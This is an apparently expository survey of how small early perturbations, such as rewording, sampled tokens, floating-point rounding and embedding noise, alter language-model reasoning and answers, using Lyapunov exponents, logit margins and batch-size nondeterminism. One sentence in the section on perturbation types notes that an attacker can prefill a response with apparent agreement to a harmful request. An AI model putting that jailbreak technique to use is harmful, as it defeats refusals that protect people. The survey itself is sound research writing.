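# Measuring how sensitive reasoning trajectories are to small early perturbations

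## How a model's reasoning unfolds and what it means for it to be sensitive

A large language model produces text one token, or piece of text, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next. A small change near the start of a response can therefore affect every later word. Its effect can also fade if the model reaches the same answer by another route. A trajectory is the sequence of tokens, or of the model's internal states, in one generation. The sensitivity of a reasoning trajectory is how much small early changes alter what follows, especially the final answer.

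### From context to next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It generates one token at a time. At each step, the model takes in the context, which consists of the user's request and everything generated so far, and computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the software appends it to the context for the next step. Generation stops when the model produces an end token or the output reaches a length limit.

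Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added to the context, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" is most likely, at 0.77. If the rule had picked "your" instead, the next distribution would have been different.

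There are two common decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities spread. If y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 62% and 38%. As T approaches zero the leading token takes nearly all the probability, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding. Not every model offers it: *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that some reasoning models reject temperature zero while reasoning is switched on.

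### Chain of thought, rollouts and prefill

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that a model generates before its final answer. The final answer is a short result, such as a number or the letter of an option. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Sufficiently capable models did substantially better on multi-step problems when the prompt asked for the steps, according to *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026). Reasoning models now produce these chains routinely.

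Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the rule used to extract the final answer from the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took one fixed set of responses by the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and scored them with three different extraction rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Length limits can also have a large effect. In another of Verma's tests, the same model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024, mainly because the shorter limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer. A small change that only makes the reasoning longer, or the answer's phrasing unusual, can therefore look like a change of answer.

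A rollout is one continuation sampled from a partial text through to its final answer. Many rollouts from the same partial text give an outcome distribution, which is the share of rollouts that end in each possible answer. This distribution can shift as the reasoning gets longer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* shows a case in which the model's predictions favour 12 at first and later move to 18, a change that the final answer alone would not reveal.

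To start a rollout partway through a response, researchers use a prefill, which means they supply the beginning of the model's response or reasoning and the model continues from there. Anthropic's documentation page *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which a user asks for the Latin name of the ant and offers three options. The developer begins the response with "The answer is (" and allows one more token, and the model outputs "C". The network processes prefilled tokens as context in the same way as tokens it generated itself.

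Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and its newer models return an error if a request includes one. Outside researchers therefore cannot use prefills to start rollouts from a chosen position in the newer models, though they can do so with open-weight models they run on their own hardware.

### What counts as a small change

Researchers have studied five kinds of perturbation, and three of them arise without anyone intending them.

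Rewording is the most familiar perturbation, since two people seldom phrase a question the same way. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) perturbed the prompts of programming tasks and examined how the reasoning before the code changed. It sometimes grew longer and more circular and sometimes shrank to fewer steps. The most disruptive pattern was branching, in which the reasoning maintained several competing interpretations of the task.

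Sampling a different token is just as ordinary, since it can happen at any temperature above zero. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of asking who the British head of state is. Reasoning that opens by giving the current year as 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth, while 2024 leads to King Charles. Bigelow and colleagues expected most of the likely substitutions to change only the wording, and looked for the exceptions, now usually called forking points. Researchers can also force a particular token instead of waiting for it to be sampled.

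Rounding errors are the perturbations users are least likely to suspect. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that high-throughput software chooses this order according to the shape of the computation. That shape depends on which other requests the server is handling in the same batch. The order of addition changes the last digits of the token scores, which can reverse the ranking of the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. The same prompt can then yield different text even at temperature zero.

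The other two kinds need someone to intervene, and one of them is noise in the input's internal representation. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an experimenter with access to the network can change those numbers slightly. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) did this to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters under greedy decoding. It perturbed embeddings instead of words because the size of the disturbance can then be fixed, whereas swapping in a synonym has no obvious magnitude. In roughly 90% of its pairs of runs, the two texts began identically while the difference persisted in the internal states. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. Controlling the size of the disturbance also lets researchers study how fast the runs separate, which physicists express with Lyapunov exponents.

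The last kind of perturbation is a sentence inserted or altered in the reasoning itself. To test whether a model recovers from an error, a researcher might change a correct intermediate result to a wrong one and use a prefill to make the model continue from there. An attacker can also use a prefill to open a response with apparent agreement to a harmful request.

These perturbations are "small" in different senses. A rounding error carries no meaning, so any effect it has on the answer is arbitrary, but an altered sentence can carry a lot of information even if it is short. A model that names Queen Elizabeth after reading that the year is 2021 has drawn the right conclusion from its context, so it would be hard to call that instability. The size of an effect therefore has to be judged against the effect the change should have had.

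### Different wording, different answer, wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with four boxes of 12 and sells six. One response might read: "Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. After selling 6, the shop has 42." Another might read: "Six pencils are half a box, so three and a half boxes remain, and 3.5 × 12 = 42." The two responses differ from the first word and use different methods, but they give the same answer.

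Changing one digit of the first response gives "Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 46 pencils. After selling 6, the shop has 40." The subtraction from 46 is correct, but the final answer has changed from right to wrong. If a later run ended in 44 instead of 40, the answer would change again without affecting accuracy, since both are wrong.

There are three separate events: the wording diverges, the final answer changes, and a correct answer becomes wrong. Each can be common while the next is rare. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on the same questions at temperature zero, without chain of thought. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o did not produce ten identical texts for any of the 250 questions, but its ten extracted answers agreed on 95.2% of them. On college mathematics, the same model again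 had no question with ten identical texts, and its answers agreed on only half the questions.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only which 16-bit number format the computation used. After this change, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced identical text on 41 of 100 GSM8K problems and the same final answer on 58. TinyLlama solved barely 2% of GSM8K problems in a separate test, so most of its changed answers probably went from one wrong number to another.

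Average accuracy can miss the third event, as their result for Qwen2.5-3B shows. Accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, but the model solved nine of the 100 problems only in the first format and ten only in the second. The number format therefore determined whether the model was right on nearly a fifth of the problems. This figure should not be carried over to stronger systems, because the model was weak on this test, and Du and colleagues found such flips on only 2% of problems for a Llama model that scored 66%.

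Verma recommends comparing runs problem by problem and counting four cases: correct both times, wrong both times, correct then wrong, and wrong then correct. The table uses this method for prefix caching, in which a server saves time by reusing stored computation for an opening that several prompts share. Each row averages results over five sets of 200 GSM8K problems, run under greedy decoding with the cache off and then on.

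| Model | Texts that differ | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.90 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.00 points |

Between a third and a half of the texts changed, but only one or two problems in a hundred went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. These models would therefore look very unstable if a study reported only the first column, and almost unaffected if it reported only the last.

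### Comparing two answer distributions

Under greedy decoding, a single pair of runs can be informative because the two should match exactly if nothing has changed. But two sampled runs may end in different answers even without a perturbation, so one changed answer is only weak evidence that the perturbation had an effect. It is better to compare the distribution of outcomes across rollouts with the perturbation to the distribution across rollouts without it.

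Say that 80% of rollouts end in answer A and 20% in B before a change, and that the split is 50% to 50% after it. Call the first distribution P and the second Q. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. The value 0.3 means that 30 percentage points of probability have moved from A to B.

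The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

KL divergence is measured here in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. It measures how poorly Q approximates P, and it is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions here gives about 0.22. It is also very sensitive to rare answers. If P gives some answer a positive probability and Q gives it zero, the divergence is infinite. This is a practical problem with a few dozen rollouts, because an unlikely answer may be missing from one of the two samples. Total variation distance stays finite in such cases, but it treats a rise from 0% to 5% the same as a rise from 50% to 55%.

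Neither number shows where in the reasoning the sensitivity lies, and it may be spread unevenly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give if forced to finish at each step of its reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, that answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. In the rest, it usually changed only a few times, with long stretches of reasoning between changes. These runs were not perturbed, so a constant answer does not prove that a perturbation would have left it unchanged. Still, the pattern suggests that the outcome depends mostly on a few positions in the reasoning.

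Research on this sensitivity addresses two questions. The first is which positions in a chain of reasoning amplify a small change into a different answer, and which let it fade. The second is whether those positions explain the failures that matter in practice. These are jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and more common cases in which a harmless change to the input makes a right answer wrong.

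## Lyapunov exponents and other measures of separating trajectories

Physicists have a standard way to describe how fast small differences grow in dynamical systems, and several research groups have applied it to language models. A dynamical system consists of a state and a fixed rule that turns the current state into the next one, x_{t+1} = f(x_t), where x_t is the state at step t. If the rule involves no randomness, the starting state determines the whole trajectory. Even then, two nearly equal starting states can end up far apart, which physicists call sensitivity to initial conditions.

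A very simple rule that separates nearby trajectories is to double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole-number part at each step. If two trajectories start at 0.1 and 0.1001, the gap of 0.0001 between them doubles at each step and reaches about 0.1 after ten steps. The gap cannot keep doubling for long, because both numbers always stay between 0 and 1.

### The exponent and its limits

If the distance between two trajectories is d(0) at the start and grows exponentially, then after t steps it is

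d(t) = d(0) exp(λt), so that λ = (1/t) ln(d(t) / d(0))

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For the doubling rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A positive exponent means small differences grow on average, and a negative one means they shrink. A state made up of many numbers has one exponent for each independent direction, and the largest is the maximal Lyapunov exponent.

The strict definition involves two limits, and *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) stresses that their order matters. The initial distance must shrink towards zero before the time goes to infinity. With a fixed initial distance, d(t) would eventually stop growing, and dividing by an ever larger t would give an exponent of zero even for the doubling rule. No experiment can take either limit, so researchers measure finite-time exponents, which are growth rates over a chosen number of steps. These vary from one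 stretch of a trajectory to another, but the tutorial *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) explains that they cluster more tightly around the true exponent as the stretches get longer.

Suppose the distance between two runs of a language model grows from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 40 tokens. Then λ = ln(1000)/40, or about 0.17 per token. If the growth is steady, the distance doubles every four tokens and is about 0.003 halfway through. Halving the initial distance would delay the runs from reaching a distance of 0.1 by only four tokens.

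Now suppose the distance stays at 0.0001 for 39 tokens and jumps to 0.1 at the fortieth. The endpoints are the same, so the formula again gives 0.17, even though the distance did not grow exponentially. Halving the initial difference might delay the jump by hundreds of tokens, or prevent it. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all 41 distances would distinguish the two cases. Steady exponential growth gives a slope of 0.17 and a perfect fit, whereas the jump gives a slope of 0.024 and a line that accounts for only 7% of the variation. An exponent reported without the curve, or at least the quality of the fit, could describe either case.

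### State, time and distance in a language model

Strictly, a language model's state is everything that determines its next token, which is the whole context. Most studies track only the hidden state of the newest token, a list of numbers that the network updates at each layer. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, this list has 1,536 entries. They found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and concluded that the effective state extends over many tokens, so they compared sliding windows of 16 tokens to estimate exponents.

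Jaca and colleagues call a trajectory horizontal if it follows the newest token's hidden state from one generated token to the next, at a fixed layer. A vertical trajectory follows a single token through the layers during one forward pass. Vertical trajectories fit the theory less well because each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and a network with 28 layers allows only 28 steps. Exponents per layer and per token also have different units, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared.

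There is no standard distance between hidden states either. Cosine distance, a common choice, is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Dynamic time warping aligns two trajectories that move at different speeds before comparing them, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest mismatch between two sets of points. For the same pair of runs, Jaca and colleagues saw a gradual rise with some measures and a sharp step with others. The curves were also smoother when they compared the meaning of whole sentences, using a separate model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. Any measure that averages over a stretch of text will turn a jump into a slope, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the trajectories separated gradually.

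### Growth from layer to layer

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the exponent to the vertical direction. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent compares a small change δ_m at layer m with the change δ_{m,n} that it causes at a later layer n:

λ_{m,n} = (1 / (n − m)) ln(|δ_{m,n}| / |δ_m|)

as δ_m becomes very small. They call it "quasi" because the layers differ from one another and there are only finitely many of them.

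Li and colleagues ran Qwen2-14B, a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, on the input "Cats are animals". They changed one of these numbers at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value. They then ran the next layer and labelled each number in its output divergent if it had moved by more than the original change, and convergent otherwise. The shallow layers mostly gave convergence, while the deeper ones gave pronounced divergence.

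But checking one number at a time can mislead. If a change of 0.01 in one number becomes a change of 0.001 in all 5,120, every position counts as convergent, although the overall length of the change has grown from 0.01 to about 0.07. Jaca and colleagues measured overall length and found nearly the opposite pattern. In their model, a perturbation to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. The two studies differ in model, perturbation and measure, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, and it remains unsettled which depths amplify small changes.

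Li and colleagues also tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions. At every layer, they set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero, and accuracy fell by more than 20%. They present this as a sign of chaos, but the intervention alters about 256 numbers per token at each of 40 layers, which could reduce accuracy even in a network without any exponential growth. They also defined an exponent for the horizontal direction, across generated tokens, but did not measure it.

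Jaca and colleagues then examined which parts of a layer stretch a perturbation. A layer's two main computations are self-attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's hidden state separately. For each computation, they calculated the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how tiny changes in the input alter the output, and used it to find the largest factor by which the computation can stretch a perturbation. This factor exceeded 1 at every layer for both computations, and for attention it grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

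Normalisation has the opposite effect. It rescales a hidden state to a standard length before each of the two computations, which removes any part of a perturbation that only lengthens the state. If earlier layers have made the state large, rescaling also shrinks the perturbation by the same factor. The perturbation does not vanish altogether, because a residual connection adds the unnormalised input of each computation to its output. Jaca and colleagues repeated the layer analysis on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and got qualitatively the same results.

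Stretching at every layer does not guarantee growth through the whole network, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found an example of this effect in a small Qwen model whose output was fed back as its input. The model settled into a cycle of eight steps. Every step stretched some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, but all directions shrank over the full cycle.

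*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that normalisation limits growth. It studies networks that apply the same self-attention layer repeatedly, mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. A Lyapunov exponent is easier to interpret here than across the layers of an ordinary model because the rule is the same on each pass. In networks with normalisation, the exponents clustered around zero, and only these networks reached high accuracy. Networks whose design forces every pass to lower an energy function had negative exponents and did worse.

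The successful networks had a slightly positive maximal exponent, about 0.1 per pass. At that rate, a small difference grows about fivefold over the 16 passes used in training. This growth is modest, though Tomihari and Karakida did observe sensitivity to initial conditions. Their networks lacked feed-forward blocks, positional encoding and the masking that hides later tokens from earlier ones. The exponent thus describes repeated computation on one input, not the rate at which two generated texts separate.

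### Runs that stay together and then jump

The most detailed measurements on generated text are the horizontal ones by Jaca and colleagues. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding on essay prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added random changes of fixed length, usually 0.00035 or 0.0004, to each prompt's embeddings. Much smaller changes would have been lost in 16-bit rounding, and much larger ones could have altered the first generated token, in which case the experiment would have compared two unrelated prompts.

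As the previous section described, about 90% of the pairs first produced identical text and then separated abruptly. During the identical phase, the distance between hidden states sometimes shrank, which made the finite-time exponent negative. Once one token differed, the exponent became positive and the distance rose quickly to a plateau. Jaca and colleagues fitted an exponential to the part of the curve before the plateau, but the fit was generally poor. Their curves look much more like the 39 flat tokens followed by a jump than like steady doubling.

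Greedy decoding explains the jump, because a slight change in the scores does not change the text unless it reverses the order of the top two. The gap between those two scores is the logit margin. If the margin is around 2 at most positions and a perturbation shifts it by 0.01, the text will stay the same until the model reaches a position where the margin is below 0.01. How long that takes depends largely on how often the top two scores are nearly tied, which an exponential growth rate does not capture.

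Jaca and colleagues therefore supplement the exponent with the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs first choose different tokens. They treat its distribution over many pairs of runs as a counterpart of the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For both measures, a shorter time means greater sensitivity. The first-divergence time has the considerable advantage of requiring no curve fitting or choice of distance measure.

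This measure also has drawbacks. If two runs are still identical when generation ends, the experiment gives only a lower bound on when they diverge, and leaving such pairs out would make a model look more sensitive than it is. The first difference may also be trivial, such as "so" in place of "therefore". The experiment used essay prompts, which have no single correct answer, so it could show when the wording diverged but not whether an answer changed or became wrong.

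To test how a perturbation in the prompt reaches later tokens, Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to the most recent w tokens and varied w. With w = 1, each token attends only to itself, and the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed identical until generation ended, and with large windows they separated, but only after a delay.

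The stability of the middle range is surprising. Jaca and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized window contains enough shared context to keep the first generated tokens the same. These identical tokens then fill the window, and the perturbed prompt drops out of it. In a network with many layers, the hidden states of the tokens in between could still carry traces of the prompt forward, so the explanation also requires these traces to be too weak to change which token is chosen.

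The result also affects how to interpret late splits in the text of the ordinary model, whose attention covers the whole context. The perturbed prompt continues to affect every later step in that model, whereas in the textbook set-up the experimenter displaces the state once and then leaves the system alone. A late split may therefore occur at the first near tie between candidate tokens that a constant disturbance could reverse, and need not mean that the disturbance had been growing.

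### Is it chaos?

Chaos in the strict sense means, roughly, that trajectories stay within bounds, never settle into a repeating cycle, and separate exponentially from their neighbours. Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show hallmarks of chaos. Their evidence includes the separation of nearby runs and recurrence plots, which mark when a trajectory returns close to an earlier state. For the deeper layers, these plots contain short diagonal lines like those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Their estimates also suggest that the hidden states occupy a low-dimensional part of the available space.

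The evidence for exponential separation is weaker. Distances between hidden states saturate quickly, as they must in any bounded system, which leaves only a short period in which to look for exponential growth, and the fits in that period were poor. The runs are also finite, and all the trajectory measurements come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jaca and colleagues accept that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the maximal exponent, and they recommend using such quantities for comparison and diagnosis, not as precise constants.

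A more basic objection is that text is discrete. Under greedy decoding with a fixed context length, there are only finitely many possible contexts, so the model would eventually return to an earlier context and repeat itself forever. This rules out chaos in the strict sense but matters little in practice. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a context of 3,096, the number of possible contexts has about 16,000 digits, and no run will come near exhausting them. The more serious problem is that the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token, so the limit in which d(0) goes to zero has no meaning for the text itself.

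*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) uses "chaotic" more loosely, to describe the fragmented boundaries between regions where one or the other of two nearly tied tokens wins. These boundaries result from rounding at a single step and involve no trajectory. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) does measure the growth of perturbations over 16 steps of a recurrent computation, but states that this is not an asymptotic Lyapunov exponent.

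Jones changed the system so that the strict concepts would apply. At each step, the model receives a "soft token", the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, and the model reads only the latest soft token. This makes the state continuous and keeps the update rule fixed, so Lyapunov exponents are well defined. Jones found positive exponents in Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. Temperature alone could produce them in eleven of fourteen dense models, which use all their parameters at every step.

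Whether differences grow depends on how the probability spreads over the vocabulary. At very high temperatures, changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities, and nearby states draw together. At very low temperatures, one token usually has almost all the probability, so a small change in the scores barely moves the average. In between, several tokens share the probability, and a slight shift in their probabilities can move the average a long way. The largest exponents in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. At these rates, a difference of one millionth becomes as large as the state within about 15 to 50 steps.

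In this system, the exponent also usefully predicts when two runs will separate. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic loops of a small model twice, with the two runs differing only by rounding errors. The runs separated in 190 cases, usually close to the step the exponent implied. First-divergence times under greedy decoding don't allow similar predictions because they depend on where near ties happen to occur.

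Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic, and one result shows that changes in internal states do not necessarily change the text. With one setting, the exponent was clearly positive, at 0.091 per step, yet the most probable tokens followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps. The probabilities varied irregularly, but never enough to change which token was most probable.

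For ordinary text generation, "chaos" is therefore best treated as an analogy. The measurements support the narrower claim that a small disturbance can have no visible effect for a long time and then, when the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied, change everything that follows.

### An exponent for committees of models

Exponents are easier to estimate when the tracked quantity can change by small amounts. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five language-model agents that debated a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated numerical preferences over three options. The researchers averaged the agents' preferences and measured the distance between these averages in different runs of the same debate. Their exponent is the slope of the logarithm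 of that distance over rounds 3 to 20. Because each round contains five complete messages, this rate per round cannot be compared with a rate per token.

The table gives their results for a health-policy question, using commercial models run at temperature zero. In the single-model committees, all five agents were copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The mixed committees combined five different models from four companies. The last column converts each slope into total growth.

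| Committee | Exponent per round | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Single model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

The differences between these runs arose in the companies' own systems, not from a deliberate perturbation. Those systems can introduce new differences in every round, which makes the exponents hard to interpret. If two committees drifted apart at random, the distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. An exponential fitted to that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives an exponent of about 0.05, which is close to two of the four values in the table. Only the mixed committee without roles separated clearly faster than that. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that such reruns are weaker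 evidence of amplification than a controlled test.

Their controlled test ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single machine, with settings that made repeated debates identical to the last character. The researchers then changed the wording or formatting of the question in 20 versions that kept the same facts and options. The distance between debates grew in nearly all of the 12 policy scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents each gave one independent judgement without debating, the recommendation often depended less on the wording. Debate therefore seems to add to a sensitivity that the individual models already have.

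Feedback through earlier text appears to be one cause. In further tests with the commercial models, cutting the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last three lowered the exponent in all four scenarios. The agents also reread the question in every round, so its altered wording kept influencing them throughout the debate, as with the perturbed prompts of Jaca and colleagues. Shimao and colleagues describe their exponent as an operational index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

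### Finding the token that mattered

A Lyapunov exponent is an average over many steps, so it doesn't identify which token changed the answer. A run decided at token 5 can have the same exponent as one decided at token 200. The first-divergence time gives the position where the wording first differed, but the answer may have depended on a much later choice.

In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the committee researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), tested whether a perturbation's effect depends on its position. They selected tokens with small and large logit margins from the first ten tokens of an agent's message. At the chosen token, they displaced the hidden state once, at a late layer, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. At least one changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin positions and in none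 of 2,560 trials at high-margin positions.

The largest of these displacements were as long as the hidden state itself. With displacements of at most a tenth of that length, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and still in none of the high-margin ones. Direction also mattered. Displacements calculated to narrow the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for displacements of the same size that widened it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe the event as a switch in the top-ranked token, "not an asymptotic-chaos claim".

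They then followed 15 of the changed messages from low-margin positions to the end of the debate. The text remained different in all 15 cases, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. The researchers selected these cases, so the proportions do not estimate how often a changed token changes a decision. The cases do show that the wording can easily change where the margin is small, and that most of these changes may not affect the outcome. To find the changes that do, researchers locate forking points by sampling many rollouts from each position and comparing their final answers.

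## How rounding errors turn into different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens, which end with Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

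The runs differed only in their rounding errors. Rounding is the cleanest natural experiment on tiny perturbations because the prompt, the weights and the decoding rule stay the same, no researcher chooses what to disturb, and the disturbance carries no meaning. But researchers also cannot choose which positions it tests, so it tests only those where the top candidate tokens happen to be nearly tied.

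### Why the order of addition changes

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of the terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added, so the total is 1.

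The order of additions varies because the server processes requests in batches of different sizes. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. The additions for a request are therefore grouped differently on a busy server than on a quiet one. The type and number of GPUs can change the grouping too. A popular explanation is that the GPU's parallel cores finish unpredictably, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time.

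### From a sum to a changed token

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) followed these errors through three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, comparing batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically shifted the hidden states at the end of the prompt by about 1% of their length. In float16, the shift was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra binary digits of precision (2³ = 8). The error grew by a median factor of only 1.01 per layer, with no exponential amplification.

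The network's last step turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In TinyLlama, Du and colleagues found that switching between the two 16-bit formats typically shifted each score by about 0.026. Whether this changes the chosen token depends on the logit margin. Let z_a be the leading token's score, z_b a rival's score, and Δ_a and Δ_b the shifts in the two scores. The rival takes the lead exactly when

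Δ_b − Δ_a > z_a − z_b

An error that raises both scores equally therefore has no effect. Du and colleagues compared prompts whose texts diverged with prompts whose texts stayed the same. The errors inside the network were slightly larger for the prompts whose texts stayed the same, but the average margin was 0.04 for the diverging prompts and 5.7 for the others.

Rounding also affects the scores themselves. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 has 128 values, spaced 0.125 apart. Suppose two tokens have scores of 20.07 and 20.05 before rounding. They round to 20.125 and 20, so the first token wins by 0.125. If adding in a different order makes the scores 20.055 and 20.065, the rounded values swap and the second token wins. If both scores fall just below 20.0625, they tie at 20, and the choice depends on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

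An example from Yuan and colleagues closely fits this arithmetic. At the point where two runs diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their scores, so the first pair implies a gap of about 0.125, or one bfloat16 step, and the second implies a tie.

Near ties are rare but account for most of these changes. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared greedy texts from two procedures that should produce identical output except for rounding, and found 47 distinct points where the texts diverged. The median margin at these points was 0, compared with 3.0 across all 30,000 generated positions. The largest margin at a point of divergence was 0.023, and only 1.1% of all positions had a margin that small.

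The number of near ties and the size of the errors together determine how often tokens change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small, independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ in each score. If ρ is the density of margins near zero, then

share of tokens that change ≈ ρσ / √π

If 1% of a model's margins are below 0.02, ρ is about 0.5. With σ at 0.02, about one token in 180 would change. If each position had the same independent chance of changing, only 0.3% of runs would reach 1,000 tokens without a change. With errors eight times smaller, about half would. Long chains of reasoning therefore diverge far more often than short answers, and extra precision delays the first change but doesn't rule it out.

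Once a token has changed, the new text matters far more than the original error. Khatri trained small classifiers to predict properties of the input, such as whether a message was spam, from the hidden states. The classifiers' outputs differed between two runs in at most 0.15% of cases when the runs had generated the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the tokens had diverged. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern with perturbed embeddings, where runs stayed together and then jumped apart.

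After diverging, the two texts sometimes share wording again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then on a busy server. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. But comparing the texts by position can exaggerate how much they differ, because one extra word shifts everything after it. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the diverged texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the original.

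### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these changes affect results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model used greedy decoding to answer every problem in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

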